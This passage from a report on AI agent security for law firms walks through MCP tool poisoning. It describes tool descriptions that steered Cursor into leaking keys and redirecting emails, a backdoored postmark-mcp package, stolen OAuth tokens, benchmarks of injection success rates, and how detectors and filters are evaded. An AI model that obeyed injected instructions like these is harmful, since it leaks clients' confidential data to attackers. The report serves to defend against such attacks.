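Some MCP servers run on the user's computer and take their credentials from its settings. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a local server is a downloaded program that may have direct access to the user's system. A lawyer who installs one is trusting its publisher with both the computer and the connected service.

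### Instructions in a tool description

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) coined the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that hide instructions in a tool's description. The researchers connected the coding agent Cursor to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read a private login key and a file of credentials for other MCP servers, and to pass their contents in a spare parameter. Cursor followed them. It asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window did not show the key, so even a careful user would have seen little more than a request to add two numbers.

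A malicious citation formatter could do the same to a law firm. Its description might list a summary of the matter as a required parameter, and a model might well supply it, because many legitimate tools need some background. The tool call itself would then leak the summary to the tool's operator, who, unlike the operator of the docket service in the associate's set-up, is the attacker.

Invariant Labs, which makes security tools for agents, demonstrated the attack but did not measure how often it works. SkillSafe's *MCP Tool Poisoning* cites a January 2026 paper that reached attack success rates of up to 84.2 percent across 12 agents. That figure is second-hand and is the highest result, so the average could be much lower. There is still little research on connectors. Chu counted seven peer-reviewed papers on MCP security by April 2026 and found no published defence against MCP attacks that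 persist across sessions.

### One connector can redirect another

In a second test, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one that again offered a tool for adding numbers. This time, the adding tool's description included a false rule that all emails had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. Cursor then sent all emails to the attacker, even when the user named a different recipient.

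The attack only required the malicious tool's description to be in the agent's context. The agent didn't have to call the tool, so a log of tool calls would show only the trusted email tool, with the wrong address among its parameters.

A firm therefore can't judge connectors one at a time. A deadline calculator with no access to email can still change how the agent uses the email tool, because both tools' descriptions are in the agent's context. With ten connectors, there are 90 ways (10 × 9) for one to influence another. If the software loads only the three that a task needs, there are six. Checking each recipient against the matter's contact record would also have stopped the diverted emails, whichever description caused them.

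MCP lets a server label its tools, for example as read-only or destructive, which can help a client decide when to ask the user for approval. But the project that maintains the standard warned in March that a server could label a tool read-only and still delete files with it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients are supposed to treat labels as unreliable unless they come from a trusted server, but the project says most clients treat any installed server as trusted. Security therefore depends more on which connectors are installed than on how their tools are labeled.

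### Connectors that change after approval

A server that was safe when the user approved it can become unsafe later. It can change its tool descriptions after approval, which Invariant Labs calls a "rug pull". It can also change its code while keeping the same descriptions, as happened with postmark-mcp.

Postmark sends email for other software. Someone copied the code of a genuine Postmark connector from GitHub and published it on npm, a public registry of software packages, according to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*. Koi Security, which found the problem, reports that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email to the publisher's address. Postmark has confirmed that the package impersonated it and that the company had not published its own MCP server on npm.

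ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the change to 17 September 2025 and reports more than 1,643 downloads. That number doesn't show how many people installed version 1.0.16 or how many emails the publisher received. Koi Security's figure of thousands of stolen emails is an estimate.

In this case, the agent requested one email to one client, and the connector sent a second copy that was not visible to the model. The attack did not involve deceiving the model. The firm's record of tool calls would show the correct recipient, so only the mail service's records could reveal the copy. A reviewer who read every line of version 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong, but checking Postmark's website might have raised the question of who had published the package.

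Pinning would have kept the bad version out. A firm that pins a package keeps the exact version it reviewed and installs a newer one only after another review. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to review updates promptly.

Pinning the code doesn't work for a remote server, because its supplier can replace the program at any time. The firm can still pin the tool descriptions, as Invariant Labs recommends. Software computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes) of each description at approval and blocks the tool if the hash later differs. The July 2026 revision of MCP makes this easier. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), tool lists no longer vary from one connection to the next, and servers should return the tools in a consistent order. But comparing hashes would not have exposed the blind copies, because the description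 did not have to change.

### Skills, plugins and the limits of a review

Community-built skills raise a related problem, because the model is meant to follow their instructions. For example, a lawyer at another firm might write a skill for reviewing confidentiality agreements and share it in a public registry. Legal Builder Hub, the Anthropic plugin that installs such skills, repeats its security, licence and freshness checks at every update. Reviewing updates is the right design, given the postmark-mcp case. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement what the security review looks for.

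A good review could detect invisible characters, a command that sends files to an unfamiliar server, or a request for email access from a skill that only formats citations. It could also compare each update with the previous version, which would have made the extra line in postmark-mcp easy to see.

Some harmful skills would pass review. A skill might tell the model to fetch the latest checklist from a web page, and the page could be harmless on the day of the review and malicious a month later. A program can also wait for a certain date or client name before it does anything harmful. Bad legal advice is the hardest to catch because only a lawyer who knows the subject would notice it. If a skill tells the agent to accept uncapped indemnities as market standard, it contains no suspicious code, and an injection filter would struggle to flag it because every line of a skill is an instruction.

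Claude's directory alone lists more than 950 MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and firms will have skills to review as well. Most firms can realistically review only a few dozen candidates.

### Permissions that accumulate

A connector can have too much access even if it isn't malicious. Under the MCP rules, a client should request only the scopes it needs, and a server should name those scopes when it rejects the first request. If the server names none, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. The client then gets a broad token if the supplier carelessly listed too many scopes.

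Permissions also tend to grow. Suppose the associate's agent starts with a token for reading files, and in March she asks it to save a memo. The server rejects the call and names the missing scope. The client then requests a new token with both the old scopes and the new one, to keep its earlier permissions. If nobody removes the write permission, the agent still has it in June, when she only wants a summary of an opponent's letter.

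Researchers at Cato Networks demonstrated an attack on the software company Atlassian by submitting a malicious support ticket from outside the company (Willison, 2025). When an employee used an AI tool connected through MCP to work on the ticket, the injected instructions ran with the employee's internal privileges, even though summarising a ticket requires little access beyond the ticket itself. Private data ended up in the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

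Narrower settings only help if people turn them on. GitHub's connector has a read-only mode, but the Model Context Protocol project reports that only about 17 percent of users enable it. Scopes are also coarse, and one for reading files usually covers every file the user can open, in every matter. iManage's account of how Claude's legal plugin works with a document system says a plugin can't compensate for a confused permissions model and "amplifies whatever order or chaos already exists".

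### Stolen tokens

The largest documented theft of this kind used the same sort of token, though it did not involve MCP. It involved Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their own customer records, and some had also connected it to their email.

Attackers got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens for these connections, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte. The Google Threat Intelligence Group found that they used the tokens from 8 to at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. On 9 August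 the attackers also opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes connected to Drift's email feature, Wiz reports.

The victims' staff had done nothing wrong in August. They had approved a connection months or years earlier, and the token was later stolen from a supplier. A request made with a stolen token looks legitimate to the service that receives it, so a strong password gives no protection at that point. A legal AI supplier that holds tokens for several hundred firms' document stores would be an equally attractive target, and the files in those stores would be far more sensitive than sales records.

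According to Field Effect, Salesloft revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce on 20 August, 12 days after the first known use of the stolen tokens. Google confirmed the theft of the email tokens only on 28 August, 19 days after the attackers opened the mailboxes. A firm that cut off only the Salesforce connection on 20 August would have left any other Drift connection in place for another week. Google therefore advised organisations to revoke and replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift.

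Short-lived access tokens would have helped only partly, because the attackers also took refresh tokens. One remedy is to issue a new refresh token at every use and cancel the old one. If a thief and the genuine client both use the same token, the second attempt fails and the authorisation server can raise an alarm. MCP requires this replacement only for public clients, such as desktop programs, which can't store a secret securely. A hosted product must usually send its own secret with the refresh token, but an intruder inside the supplier's systems may find both.

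An attacker can also get a token without breaking into a supplier. Some MCP servers are intermediaries that use a single identity at an outside service for all their users. After the associate approves that identity once, the service may leave a cookie in her browser and skip the consent page next time. The attacker registers a client with the intermediary and sends her a link. When she clicks it, the service detects the cookie and skips the consent page, and the intermediary sends the authorisation code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. This is another confused deputy attack, though it doesn't involve a language model. The Model Context Protocol guidance requires intermediaries to obtain consent for each client separately, on a page that shows the client's name, the scopes and the address that will receive the tokens.

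### When a supplier mixes up its customers

A faulty connector can expose one customer's data to another without any attacker. Asana, which makes project-management software, launched an optional MCP server in early May 2025. On 4 June, it found a fault that could have let MCP users see other organisations' data, according to UpGuard (2025), which cites Asana's disclosure to customers. The MCP user's permissions limited the exposure, but the data could include comments and uploaded files. Asana estimated that the fault affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025).

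Asana shut down the server from 5 to 17 June and reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand (SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025)). The fault lasted at most about five weeks. The estimate of 1,000 covers possible exposure and does not show how many people opened someone else's file.

For a law firm, the other customer could be opposing counsel, since two firms in the same lawsuit may well use the same document system. The firm could not have prevented a fault like Asana's or seen it in its own logs, because the stray requests came from other customers. It can wait before connecting sensitive matters to a connector that is only a month old, and it can ask how the supplier tests that each customer's data stays separate.

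Two changes in the July 2026 revision are safe if suppliers implement them correctly, but they create new opportunities for such faults. MCP no longer keeps track of sessions, so a server that must remember something between calls gives the client software an identifier, called a handle, to send back. If the server doesn't check that the handle belongs to the caller, anyone who obtains or guesses one can access another user's work. Servers also now mark the results of file reads as public or private, which determines whether shared systems that relay them may keep a copy. If a supplier mistakenly marks a client's memo as public, one of those systems might deliver it to someone else.

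### What the current MCP rules require

The latest revision of the Model Context Protocol is from July 2026, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next one. Authorisation is optional in the July 2026 revision, as it was in the previous one (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The other rules below apply to remote servers that use authorisation, and most of the details about tokens come from Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

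| Measure | Current rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Optional | A server may accept requests without a token |
| Tokens bound to one server | The client must name the server, and the server must reject tokens issued for others | Works fully only if the authorisation server supports it |
| Forwarding the client's token to another service | Forbidden | The server needs its own token for that service, which a thief could take |
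| Minimal scopes | Recommended | One scope may cover every file the user can open |
| Short-lived access tokens | Recommended | No maximum lifetime |
| New refresh token at each use | Required for public clients | Hosted products |
| Checking which authorisation server replied | The client must check any name in the reply | Authorisation servers don't yet have to give one |

*Update To MCP Authorization Spec*, on den.dev, describes a phishing problem in which a user searches the web for a connector and lands on a convincing fake. Binding each token to one server addresses this problem because a token issued only for the fake server cannot be used at the genuine service.

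The last row concerns the mix-up attack, in which a malicious authorisation server gets the client to send it a code that an honest server issued. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the revision, this is more of a danger in MCP than elsewhere because one client deals with many servers. Clients must also keep the credentials from each authorisation server separate.

None of these rules ensures that a tool description is truthful or prevents a supplier from adding a line of code. A supplier can follow the standard and still issue tokens that last a year, so a firm should ask how long the tokens last, who stores them and what each scope covers.

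### Approving connectors and cutting them off

An approved list of connectors lets the firm make these checks once, before anyone connects. Checking first matters because the agent's software follows web addresses that the server supplies during set-up, and a malicious server can supply addresses inside the firm's network. For each connector, the list should record the publisher (confirmed on the service's own website), the reviewed version, the hashes of the descriptions, the permitted scopes and the company that holds the tokens.

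Firms can now enforce much of this centrally. An MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which the Model Context Protocol blog describes as stable, lets an administrator approve a connector through the firm's own login system. In Anthropic's version, lawyers automatically get the connectors approved for their groups when they first log in. They no longer see a consent page, which many would have accepted without reading, but one mistaken group setting could connect 500 lawyers at once.

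The agent should also have its own identity. If a scheduled agent sorts new enquiries at night with the associate's token, the document store records her as the reader of every file the agent opens, and the firm can't block the agent without blocking her. With a separate account, the agent could have access to only the intake folder, and its actions would appear under its own name.

According to the MCP roadmap, the protocol's authorisation rules are designed for a person with a browser, and existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived refresh tokens. The maintainers plan to standardise identities for agents and finish a method that ties a token to a cryptographic key held by the client, so that a thief who copied only the token could not use it.

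Until then, a firm depends heavily on revoking tokens quickly, and it should test this before an emergency. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, without consulting the authorisation server, so a revoked token keeps working until it expires. The firm can connect a test account, have the agent fetch a harmless file every minute, revoke the connection and see how long the files keep arriving. If they arrive for another 50 minutes, a thief could have kept using a stolen token for that long after the firm revoked it.

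## How well do trained models and filters resist injected instructions?

Most attacks on a lawyer's agent work only if the model acts on something it reads, although a thief with a stolen token can bypass the model. Developers train their models to resist injected instructions, and suppliers add filters to detect them. In the developers' own tests, attack success rates have fallen sharply over the past year. To interpret a low rate, a firm needs to know who attacked, how often they tried and how much ordinary work the protected agent still finished.

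### How a test works

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is a typical test of resistance to injected instructions. It simulates an office with email, files, chat and bank accounts. Each security test pairs a user task, such as scheduling a meeting, with an attacker's injected task, such as sending private data to a stranger. The tester puts instructions for the injected task in text that one of the agent's tools will return. Software then checks whether the agent carried out each task.

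An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the injected task. AgentDojo also records how many user tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, because an agent that refused to open any email would be secure but useless. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) lists 97 user tasks in AgentDojo: 40 in general office work, 21 in Slack, 20 in travel and 16 in banking.

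In the first AgentDojo tests, the best models completed fewer than two-thirds of the user tasks even without an attack, and attacks on them succeeded less than a quarter of the time. Those scores are now out of date. Researchers still use AgentDojo to compare defences, but developers have had two years to study its standard attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Claude models score too close to perfect on most public benchmarks for the results to tell one model from another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company dropped a prompt injection test called "Connectors" for the same reason.

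### The newest published rates

Both developers now report results on the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped build the benchmark. Participants in a public competition looked for ways to make agents leak data, destroy files or move money. The version Anthropic used has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models.

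| Model | Published by | Test | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July | IPI, 1,130 attacks | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic, July | IPI, 1,130 attacks | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, September | IPI, 1,810 attacks | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September | IPI, 1,810 attacks | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan, December | Frontier Hazard Tracker | 2.3% |
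| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan, December | Frontier Hazard Tracker | 94.3% |

Attack success rates from different sources aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, for example, was 20 percent on one set of attacks and 27 percent on a larger one. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on the first set, and Astra's was about a third of Sol's on the second. This rough comparison suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra. With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2 percent for Opus 5 and 3.1 percent for Sol.

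Google has published less that a buyer can use. According to VentureBeat, its card for Gemini 3 gave relative improvements instead of absolute rates. The figure for Gemini 4 Argon comes from a tracker that Gray Swan launched in December. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the tracker, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic's latest models came close behind Google's. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it also supplies tests to the developers it ranks.

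The tracker found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were generally easier to manipulate. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A law firm might run such a model on its own servers to keep client files away from an outside supplier. These figures suggest that its agent could then be far easier to hijack through an opponent's document.

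Anthropic also reports tests in which the attackers learn from their failures. Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 0.56 percent of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 13 of the 40 scenarios. In a separate test, professional attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 web-browsing scenarios. They succeeded in 3.7 percent of attempts when Opus 5 had no extra safeguards, and in none when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were on.

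The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* infers a lot from zero failures in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real use, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent of scenarios. Anthropic ran the test itself and chose the scenarios.

More capable models are not always more resistant. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7 percent of the time against Mythos 5, the more capable model, and 0.93 percent against Sonnet 5. Resistance also depends on the task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in a coding test, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat later noted that other developers did not break their results down this way.

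None of these rates comes from tests on legal documents. The Legal Agent Benchmark in Anthropic's card measures how well the model does legal work, not how well it resists attack. The closest evidence is still DTap's simulated legal practice system and the filter tests that Heimann and colleagues ran on contracts. In November, PromptArmor launched *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of business workflows such as analysis of a bond portfolio. The company, which sells security services, claimed that FrontierBreach was the only known benchmark to have successfully attacked Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's tracker has since recorded a rate of 2.5 percent for that model.

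### What happened to 460,000 hostile emails

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject competition tested attacks by email, which is closer to a lawyer's daily work. Participants wrote emails meant to make an assistant send a message they chose. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) traced how far each submission got.

In the first phase, the assistant retrieved 97.7 percent of 370,724 submissions. About half got past the defences, 11 percent led the assistant to call a tool, and 0.81 percent achieved the whole goal, with the right content sent to the right address. In the second phase, 0.34 percent of 90,916 submissions achieved the whole goal. About 3,300 emails succeeded across both phases, which shows that a success rate below 1 percent can still give an attacker thousands of working messages. These rates don't predict what would happen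 in a firm's mailbox, because the competition is older than the current models and its participants could keep trying.

### Training a model to rank its sources

A developer can train a model to give the developer's instructions the most weight, to give the user's less, and to ignore any instructions in text from documents and tools. The training examples contain conflicts between these sources. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a letter that tells the reader to forward the user's files. The training rewards the model for summarising the letter and penalises it for forwarding the files. Over many examples, the model becomes more likely to behave as intended, but this is never certain.

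OpenAI now generates many of these examples automatically. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play to find weaknesses in its models. The models then train against these attacks while still having to complete legitimate tasks. In OpenAI's internal test, the share of indirect injections that the model resisted rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent with Astra.

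That cut the failure rate to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. On Gray Swan's attacks, the rate within 15 attempts fell only to about a third. The two tests measure different things, but the outside result deserves more weight. OpenAI used its GPT-Red approach both to train Astra and to test it, so some of the internal gain may reflect practice against a familiar kind of attacker.

In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Thousands of successful attacks may be rewordings of the same one, so a supplier that advertises a million training attacks should be able to explain how much they differ.

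### Marking, detecting and removing instructions

The other three defences work without retraining the main model. The easiest is to mark untrusted text by putting separators around everything a tool returns and telling the model to ignore commands between them. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A related method repeats the user's request after the retrieved text, so that the last instruction in the context is the user's. Both methods fail if the model follows the injected command anyway, and an attacker can write a passage that imitates the closing separator.

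A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that gives each piece of text a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the software blocks the text or asks a person to check it. The classifier doesn't carry out the user's task, so an injected command can't redirect it the way it can redirect the agent, but an attacker can still get past it by rewording the command. The email in the EchoLeak attack got past Microsoft's classifier by addressing a human reader.

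Removing instructions is the most drastic of the three. In the method Yu and colleagues propose, the model outputs a description of the data required from a tool before calling it, including the format and any limits on the values. For example, if the task requires an email address, software passes on the address and drops the rest of the contact record, including any instructions in the comments field.

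This doesn't work when the agent needs a whole document, so a second step shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the model goes through the text again and removes the words that prompted the call.

Yu and colleagues tested these defences on AgentDojo with three openly available models. The table shows results for two of the models under the strongest of three standard attacks.

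| Defence | gpt-oss-120b: tasks completed without attack | gpt-oss-120b: attack success | Qwen3-32B: tasks completed without attack | Qwen3-32B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 26% | 84% | 30% |
| Separators | 70% | 23% | 80% | 25% |
| Repeated request | 69% | 15% | 77% | 17% |
| Classifier | 39% | 4% | 37% | 6% |
| Extraction, then removal | 48% | 0.5% | 45% | 0.1% |

Separators barely reduced the number of tasks completed, but they did little to stop attacks. The classifier and the removal method stopped most attacks, but with either one Qwen completed barely half as many tasks as before. A firm would notice that loss every day, even when nobody attacks. The tested models are weaker than those in the 2026 legal products, so a better model might lose less work. The attacks were also fixed, and the researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't stop an attack that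 only changes a parameter. For example, if a contact record gives a false address in the correct format, the agent will use it.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to lose less of this work. Like AttriGuard, AgentSentry reruns the agent's step with a cleaned version of the retrieved text before it allows an action. These test runs cannot send an email or change a file. If the action depends on the suspect text, AgentSentry removes the instructions, keeps the facts and lets the agent continue, rather than just blocking the call.

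No attack from three standard families succeeded on AgentDojo, and the agent completed 76 percent of user tasks under attack. False alarms occurred in 2.06 to 5.15 percent of harmless cases. The extra runs take time and money. The cleaning would probably leave a false court date in place, as AttriGuard would.

### What false alarms cost

Contracts and court orders are full of commands that a filter can mistake for injected instructions, so its false alarms matter as much as its misses. If the software blocks a flagged document, an associate who asked for a summary doesn't get one. If it deletes only the flagged sentence from a court order, the summary may leave out what the court told her client to do.

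Hashmi and colleagues measured false alarms with NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts containing words that often appear in attacks, such as "ignore". A detector trained on two collections of attacks flagged 65.2 percent of the harmless texts. When the researchers added some NotInject examples to the training data, it flagged 0.6 percent of the rest. The new detector was only slightly worse at recognising attacks in one of the two collections. A legal supplier could add ordinary indemnities, protective orders and confidentiality footers to its detector's training data in the same way, but would need to test whether false alarms fell as much.

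The threshold also matters. The table shows three threshold settings from the study and what each would mean for a production of 10,000 documents, 20 of which contain injections. These projections hold only if the study's rates carry over to legal documents, which is unproven. The attacks in the study came from an NVIDIA collection that covers nine subject areas.

| Detector | False alarms on NotInject | NVIDIA attacks caught | Harmless documents flagged | Hostile documents caught |
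|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' detector, review setting | 27.73% | 100% | About 2,770 | 20 |
| The researchers' detector, strict setting | 2.06% | 2.33% | About 210 | 0 or 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as a judge, default setting | 1.47% | 75.16% | About 150 | About 15 |

With the review setting, someone would have to check more than a quarter of the production. The strict setting avoids most of that work but misses nearly every attack. Five published detectors did no better at a similarly strict setting and caught none of the NVIDIA attacks. The general model used as a judge had the best balance on this collection, as Claude did when Heimann and colleagues compared filters on contracts. But it needs a separate model call for each document, and a firm that uses an outside model must send the text to that supplier.

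Hashmi and colleagues, using recorded data rather than a working agent, found that detectors often do worse on newer attacks. When they trained and tested on a random mix of the LLMail-Inject emails, the score for predicting which emails would trigger a tool call was 0.53, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. When they trained on the first phase and tested on the second, the score fell to 0.08. A supplier's accuracy figure may therefore be a poor guide to performance on next year's attacks if the training and test emails came from the same batch.

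### When the attacker studies the defence

Most papers on defences test them against existing attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including some that used special training, marking or classifiers. Using automated search, reinforcement learning and human attackers, they achieved success rates above 90 percent against most of the defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

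In the email study, an attacker who knew the detector's internal weights could lower an email's risk score by adding ordinary words such as "please", "minutes" and "public". The detector then missed attacks it would otherwise have caught. Random harmless padding had no such effect, so a test that used only random padding would have made the detector look more robust than it was.

Anthropic cites *The Attacker Moves Second* in explaining why it no longer relies on fixed benchmarks alone. Its Shade tests partly answer the paper's criticism. For the coding test, Anthropic developed the Shade attacker on the same scenarios against earlier models, then used it on Opus 5. For the computer-use test, it optimised the attacker directly against the test cases. An open competition against the new model would be a harder test, but Anthropic was still setting up its bug bounty for Opus 5 when it published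 the card.

Anthropic argues that these tests favour the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and risk being detected with every failed attempt. That is reasonable for a stranger who sends the same email to a thousand companies, but less convincing in litigation. Law firms announce which AI products they use, and an opponent may be able to buy the same product, load it with invented matter files and practise there. The firm would see only the final version, perhaps in an ordinary letter. The opponent still wouldn't know the firm's settings or the exact request given to the agent, so an attack that worked in rehearsal might fail against the firm.

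Newer models have become harder to attack. In Anthropic's coding test with extended reasoning, Shade's success rate was 7.03 percent against Opus 4.8 and 0.56 percent against Opus 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that preventing every injection is impossible, but that developers are getting better at blocking particular ones. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

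### Why a low rate can still matter

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one success is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1 percent and n = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2 percent, an attacker would need about 350 attempts for an even chance of success, and one discovery production can contain that many documents.

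Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. They often aren't, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a model handles 100 kinds of task, and attacks always succeed on one kind and always fail on the other 99. The average success rate is 1 percent. If an attacker makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen kind of task, the chance of at least one success is still 1 percent, not the 63 percent that independence would imply. But a firm that uses the agent for the vulnerable task would lose data on the first attempt.

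Published results show the same clustering. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that single attempts succeeded 4.7 percent of the time against that older model. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent.

Opus 5's computer-use test is a more extreme case. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54 percent of all attempts succeeded with extended reasoning on. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success, but only one did. The overall rate implies about 15 successes, all in that scenario, so its success rate was about 7.5 percent. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would have a 69 percent chance of at least one success.

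An average attack success rate can overstate the danger for most tasks and greatly understate it for one. A supplier should report how many scenarios had successful attacks, as well as the share of all attempts that succeeded. A firm also needs to know whether the vulnerable scenarios resemble anything its lawyers do, such as reading a long email thread and replying.

Repeated attempts are also not independent when the attacker learns from them. If the first 20 emails reveal which wording the agent ignores, the twenty-first has a better chance than the first. Successful wording can also work elsewhere, as the IPI attacks did on several models. Detection can reduce the chance that later attempts succeed, since a firm that notices the third attempt may block the sender before the fourth.

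### Is 95 percent good enough?

In June 2025, Willison wrote that he was "deeply suspicious" of products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, because in web application security 95 percent is "very much a failing grade". Web programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, so they wouldn't accept a method that failed one time in 20. Attackers can also search deliberately for the 5 percent that get through. The best rates have improved a great deal since then, but his argument doesn't depend on the exact percentage. An opponent who wants a settlement figure needs only one successful attack, and the firm can't undo the disclosure.

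The developers combine defenses and don't claim that any one filter is enough. Anthropic uses probes to detect injected instructions in what a tool returns, and in some products adds a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call. The two checks act at different points, so an attack has to get past both. If each missed 5 percent of attacks and their misses were unrelated, 0.25 percent would get through. PYMNTS similarly describes Microsoft as combining hardened instructions, spotlighting and a detection product. It also calls a 1 percent attack success rate in an earlier Anthropic test a meaningful risk.

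The misses are probably related to some extent, because the same harmless-looking wording may get past more than one model. Anthropic's results for the probes alone are mixed. In the coding test with extended reasoning, the probes cut the attack success rate on Opus 5 from 0.56 to 0.18 percent. In the computer-use test on Opus 4.8, the rate fell only from 7.14 to 5.11 percent, and the number of scenarios where at least one attack succeeded rose from seven to eight. When the probes were combined with the tool-call classifier in the browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded.

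Filters are worth having because they stop careless attacks, like Elliott's white text, and force capable attackers to spend more time. But Willison is right that a firm should not rely on them to make a dangerous combination of tools safe. If an agent can read an opponent's letter, open the settlement file and send email without a lawyer's approval, an attack that succeeds 0.2 percent of the time could still lose the client's case with a single message. That rate is much easier to accept for an agent that can read the letter but not the file.

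## Can the system be built so that a hijacked model does little harm?

A firm can also assume that someone will eventually hijack the model, and use ordinary software to limit which actions the model can take. OpenAI similarly advises companies that authorisation and policy controls "must remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned". Such a control might check an email's recipient against a list. Because the control doesn't interpret the email, the wording can't affect the result.

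In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle more strictly, saying that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard while both the agent and its defences rely on current language models, so they propose agents that can do fewer things.

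### Meta's Rule of Two

The easiest version to apply is a rule about combining capabilities. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of these in one session. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with a fresh context, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent.

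Meta credits Willison's lethal trifecta as one inspiration for its Rule of Two, but property C covers more than the trifecta's external communication. It also includes changes inside the firm, such as removing reviewers from a Relativity workspace, even if no data leaves.

Meta's example is an email assistant. Without A, it reads mail only from trusted senders. Without B, it works in a test environment that holds no private data. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft first. Only removing C suits the associate, who has to read the opponent's motion and needs the client's file. Any agent connected to her matter files already has both A and B, because those files contain the opponent's documents, so a law firm would apply the rule mostly by restricting C.

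An agent may also switch configuration partway through a session. For example, it could search the web first, then permanently turn off outside communication before it opens internal systems. Starting a new session helps less if the old one passes on a written summary of the motion, because the summary may include the opponent's instruction.

Meta says some useful tasks don't fit the rule well, including background work where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. Overnight intake is a likely example, because the agent reads strangers' mail, searches the firm's records for conflicts and saves the results while no lawyer is watching. The rule targets only the most serious consequences. Meta doesn't claim that the rule prevents false information in an answer, or that it helps when a user approves a warning without reading it.

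### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build a restricted agent. The law-firm uses in the table are illustrations.

| Pattern | What the software enforces | Possible use in a law firm | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
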